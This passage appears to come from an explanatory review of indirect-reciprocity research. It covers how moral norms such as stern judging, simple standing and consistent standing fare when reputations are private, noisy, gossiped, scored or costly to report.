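Murase, Kim and Baek (2022), in *Social norms in indirect reciprocity with ternary reputations*, ran a much larger search with three labels. They checked about 33 billion combinations of a norm and a strategy, and found 2,067,861 that could maintain cooperation at all the benefit-to-cost ratios they tested, from 1.1 to 10. The successful combinations shared looser versions of the principles behind the leading eight. Under these norms, people who punish defectors may be only partly excused, and defectors who make amends may recover their standing in stages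 instead of at once.

These looser conditions allow some odd moral codes. Under one, a good person who correctly punishes a defector drops to neutral, and the next good person they meet refuses to help them. Under another, a bad person must first help someone good to become neutral, then refuse to help someone good to become good. Murase and colleagues tested only whether each combination could resist newcomers once everyone had adopted it, so no community may ever reach many of the two million.

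## What happens when reputations are private, disputed or costly to share

Reputations in the 2018 simulations were public, so everyone used the same record of who was good. A population of 50 then needs only 50 labels, one per member. When reputations are private, each person keeps their own label for each of the other 49, for a total of 2,450 labels, and two people may label the same neighbour differently. Researchers arrange these labels in a table called an image matrix, with a row for each person judging and a column for each person judged. Public reputations are the special case in which the labels within each column are all the same.

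People in the 2018 model sometimes misread labels. If Alice misread Bob's label as bad, she would refuse to help him and might get a bad label herself. The next person to meet Bob would normally still find him good, and if Alice had been labelled bad, everyone would agree that she was bad until she made up for it. A bystander who mislabelled a donor changed the record for everybody. Because everyone consulted the same record, no mistake could leave two people with lasting and opposite opinions of someone.

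### Why disagreement spreads under stern judging

Suppose Dana and Erik both use stern judging, but Dana thinks Bob is good and Erik thinks he is bad. If they see Alice help Bob, Dana will think she is good and Erik will think she is bad, and if they see her refuse, their opinions will be reversed. Either way, they will then disagree about the next person who helps or refuses Alice. Their disagreement about Bob ends if he next deals with someone they agree on, but by then they may also disagree about several other people.

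Without new mistakes, disagreements would disappear as often as they spread. Suppose Dana and Erik each misjudge 1% of the games they watch. The chance that exactly one of them misjudges a given game is 2 × 0.01 × 0.99, or about 2%. When that happens, they disagree about the donor if they agreed about the recipient, and agree about the donor if they didn't. As long as they agree about most people, mistakes create more disagreements than they remove, so disagreements increase until Dana and Erik disagree about half the population. By then Alice and Dana also agree about Bob only half the time, so Dana approves of how Alice treats him half the time.

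In *Effect of assessment error and private information on stern-judging in indirect reciprocity*, Uchida and Sasaki (2013) proved that in a very large population of discriminators, each opinion ends up good with probability 1/2 if some people miss some games or observers ever misjudge one, regardless of the error rate. In one of their simulations, 100 people all started with good reputations, 99% of them saw each game, and observers misjudged 1% of what they saw. After 50 games, almost everyone still agreed. After 5,000, when each person had been the donor about 50 times, the image matrix, which records each person's opinion of everyone else, looked random.

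The result is very different when everyone sees every game and no one misjudges it. Discriminators then lose their good label only when they meet a good recipient and, with probability ε, fail to give the help they intended. The share of good people, r, therefore satisfies r = 1 − εr, so r = 1/(1 + ε). If ε is 0.01, about 99% of people are good. With b = 5 and c = 1, a person who plays once in each role earns about 3.9 on average in this community, compared with about 2 in the one where opinions are random.

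Random opinions also benefit defectors. Fujimoto and Ohtsuki (2023), in *Evolutionary stability of cooperation in indirect reciprocity under noisy and private assessment*, showed that when observers apply stern judging privately, they come to regard defectors as good half the time, the same as discriminators. A defector therefore receives as much help as a discriminator without ever helping others.

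### Which norms survive noise

Eight months after the *Nature* paper, Hilbe, Schmid and colleagues tested all of the leading eight with private reputations in *Indirect reciprocity with private, noisy, and incomplete information* (2018). Their main simulations used the same population size, benefit and cost as the *Nature* paper. Each person had a 90% chance of seeing a given game and misperceived 5% of what they saw. Each of the eight pairs a norm with a strategy, and each competed against only two alternatives, helping everyone and helping no one. People very rarely tried something new. Schmid's doctoral thesis, *Evolution of cooperation via (in)direct reciprocity under imperfect information* (2021), includes the study and gives the outcome for each norm.

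| Norm | κ | Bad donor refuses bad recipient | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple standing | 2 | Good | Defectors predominate |
| Stern judging | 4 | Good | Defectors predominate |
| The two unnamed norms | 6 each | Good | Defectors predominate |
| Judging | 5 | Bad | Followers coexist with defectors, and no one cooperates |
| Standing | 3 | Bad | Followers persist in moderate numbers |
| Strict standing | 4 | Bad | Followers persist in moderate numbers |
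| Consistent standing | 7 | Bad | Followers predominate |

Under the norms in the first three rows, a defector can earn a good label by refusing to help another defector. Observers who follow the judging norm do not reward such refusals with a good label, but they eventually come to see everyone as bad. Even under the three norms that survived, cooperation typically stayed below 70%.

These results weaken the 2018 case for stern judging. The most successful norm here, consistent standing, has the longest formula of the eight, and the other two survivors don't fit the 2018 pattern. Formula length alone doesn't explain the results, though, since standing has fewer literals than judging and did better. For benefits between 1.5 and 5, consistent standing could also be invaded by people who followed the same norm except that they condemned good donors for refusing bad recipients.

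Fujimoto and Ohtsuki asked which norms would last once a whole community had adopted them. They assumed that everyone is a discriminator and sees every game, but makes mistakes independently. They checked all 16 second-order norms against one another mathematically. Only three could resist all the others: simple standing, "always bad" and shunning, under which a donor is good only after helping a good recipient. Stern judging could not, whatever the error rate or the benefit of receiving help.

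Simple standing works better because its observers approve of all help. If Alice helps Bob, Dana and Erik both think well of her even if they disagree about him. They can disagree about her only if she refuses to help. But simple standing is stable only within a range of benefits, which narrows as mistakes become more common. With a 10% error rate, it is stable when b is 3 times c. When b is 20 times c or more, people who think well of everyone can invade, and when b is at most 1.1 times c, people who use image scoring can.

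This is compatible with the earlier simulations, in which defectors usually beat simple standing, because a stable norm may still rarely become established. Schmid's thesis also reports that a community using simple standing can resist both unconditional helpers and defectors, but only for a small set of benefits and error rates.

Murase and Hilbe (2024), in *Indirect reciprocity under opinion synchronization*, found a more general limit. They considered communities in which only one person sees each game, so that people's opinions are statistically independent. Alice's opinion of Bob then contains no information about what Charlie, who is watching, thinks of Bob. She cannot improve her standing with Charlie by choosing whom to help, only by changing how often she helps. If she helps a share p of the people she meets, her average payoff is

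(b × P_b − c) × p + a constant,

where P_b is how much more often others help her if she always helps than if she never does. This is a straight line in p, so she does best by always helping if b × P_b is greater than c, and by never helping if it is smaller. If the two are equal, every strategy earns the same and newcomers can spread by chance. Murase and Hilbe conclude that no cooperative norm is evolutionarily stable when opinions are independent, however complicated it is. Fujimoto and Ohtsuki could find stable cooperation because their observers all watch the same games, which keeps their opinions partly aligned. The proof also leaves open whether a mixture of several strategies could be stable.

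### Ways to restore agreement

One remedy is for observers to judge donors by what the donors believed. Radzvilavicius, Stewart and Plotkin explored this idea in *Evolution of empathetic moral evaluation* (2019). If Alice refuses to help Bob because she thinks he is bad, Dana approves, even if Dana thinks well of him. Under stern judging, their disagreement about Bob then no longer harms Alice's reputation. If observers always judged this way, and failed help and misjudgment each had a probability of 1%, about 98% of opinions of discriminators would be good. The formula for stern judging stays the same length, because κ counts the recipient's label as one fact whoever holds the opinion. But Dana has to know what Alice thinks of Bob, which is harder to observe than what Alice does. Someone who thought badly of everyone could also refuse to help anyone and keep a good reputation.

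Other remedies bring back something close to a public record. In 2021, Radzvilavicius, Kessinger and Plotkin proposed a public institution that judges people and broadcasts the result. Gossip can also bring opinions into line. In a model that Murase and Hilbe analyse, people meet at random and adopt each other's opinions of third parties, and if they gossip for long enough, their opinions become identical. Both remedies restore the conditions under which stern judging did well in the 2018 paper. However, κ does not include the effort of gossiping or running the institution, or the trust that either requires. Uchida and Sasaki point out that false rumours can create disagreement if they reach people one at a time.

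Schmid's thesis reports that forgiving people at random fails here, though it works well when the same two people meet repeatedly. If observers sometimes label someone good when their norm condemns that person, they do so independently, so they disagree more and cooperation falls under all of the leading eight norms. Donors who sometimes help people they consider bad can raise cooperation slightly, but the norms still fail to become established.

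Graded scores are more successful. In another thesis chapter, which Schmid and colleagues published as an article in 2023, each observer keeps a whole-number score for every other person, raises or lowers it after each act, and treats the person as good if the score reaches a threshold. Suppose the threshold is 3 and Dana and Erik both give Bob a 5. If Erik misjudges one act and lowers his score to 4, both still treat Bob as good, so the mistake doesn't affect how they judge anyone who deals with him. Four of the leading eight became more likely to evolve with such scores, and these four produced high cooperation even with a good deal of noise.

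Schmid concludes that a norm cannot be "gullible", meaning that bad people must not regain a good reputation too easily. This counts against stern judging, under which defectors gain credit for refusing to help one another. Graded scores also require a kind of memory that κ does not measure, because κ applies to yes-or-no facts, whereas a running score summarises many past acts.

Michel-Mata, Kawakatsu and colleagues (2024), in *The evolution of private reputations in information-abundant landscapes*, found a way for stern judging to sustain cooperation when reputations are private. Under their rule, called "look twice, forgive once", observers look at two of a donor's actions instead of one and label the donor good if at least one was good.

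Observers form more good opinions if they look at two acts and need only one to look right. Suppose a community of discriminators uses stern judging privately and without mistakes, and half of all opinions are good. Any single act then looks right to an observer half the time, so judging people on one act would keep the share of good opinions at 50%. The chance that at least one of two acts looks right is 1 − 0.5 × 0.5, or 75%. Once 75% of opinions are good, people agree about recipients more often, so more acts look right, and the share rises to 86%, then 94%, then 99%.

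When b was five times c, 2% of attempts to help failed and 2% of judgments were wrong, discriminators who checked two past acts and tolerated one bad one cooperated in more than 99.8% of interactions. Once common, these discriminators could resist defectors, but they could not invade a community made up almost entirely of defectors. Without this tolerance, checking two acts worked less well than checking one, because discriminators who required both acts to be good were more likely to see an isolated lapse.

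The same method also lets image scoring sustain similarly high cooperation. In the 2018 paper's notation, the two-look version of image scoring has only 2 literals (the donor helped the first time, or the donor helped the second time), while the two-look version of stern judging has 8. Stern judging therefore loses much of its advantage over the simplest norm, although the range of starting points from which a community reaches cooperation depends on the norm. In contrast to the 2018 results, some extra memory is useful here, but a little is enough. When Michel-Mata and colleagues let the number of observations evolve and made information free, people generally settled on the smallest available number above one.

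The remedy has a weakness, consistent with Murase and Hilbe's result. People who help at random, with the right probability, can invade a community in which everyone checks two of a person's past actions and forgives one bad one. A mixture of discriminators with different degrees of tolerance can keep these random helpers out.

Most models update only the donor's reputation. In *Indirect reciprocity with dual private assessment*, published in August 2026, Yukari Jessica Tham and colleagues let observers update the recipient's as well. Under the most effective rule, recipient image scoring, observers judge anyone who receives help as good and anyone who is refused as bad (Kobe University, 2026). Since discriminators help only those they think well of, an observer who follows this rule in effect copies the donor's opinion of the recipient without gossip. The team tested over a million combinations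 of norms on a supercomputer and found 61 that were both stable and highly cooperative, all of which updated recipients' reputations in some way.

In principle this should help stern judging, because observers who see Bob receive help will agree about him and so judge the next person who meets him in the same way. The 2018 measure does not cover rules about recipients, but this one would add only a single literal. Tham warns that treating people badly because others do may contribute to exclusion or bullying, and adds that researchers still need to find out whether people form reputations like this.

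### When reporting has a cost

Even a shared record needs someone to supply the information. *Social Norms of Cooperation with Costly Reputation Building*, also published in 2018 by Santos, Pacheco and Santos, models a game in which the recipient decides after each round whether to report what the donor did. Reporting has a cost for the recipient but benefits everyone, so each person is tempted to leave it to others. If the recipient doesn't report, the community in effect tosses a coin to decide whether to believe the donor helped.

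Santos and colleagues let donors anticipate, with some errors, whether a recipient would report. A donor has little reason to help someone who won't report it, so people who are expected to report receive more help, which can outweigh the cost of reporting. The simulations covered all 16 norms of up to second order, again with the same population size, benefit and cost. Cooperation was sustained only under stern judging, simple standing and a mirror image of simple standing that swaps the meanings of "good" and "bad". Stern judging did best, and the other two did equally well. Under image scoring and shunning, cooperation never rose above 20%. Under stern judging, some cooperation survived even when reporting cost a fifth as much as helping and donors misjudged about 10% of recipients' intentions.

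People in these communities needed a strategy of helping only good recipients whom they expected to report, which takes two literals instead of the ordinary discriminator's one. Once everyone reports, donors gain almost nothing by checking whether a recipient will report, and because they sometimes misjudge a recipient's intentions, they do marginally better by helping all good people. That removes the reward for reporting. Santos and colleagues also assumed that every report is honest, and left lying and malicious reports to later work.
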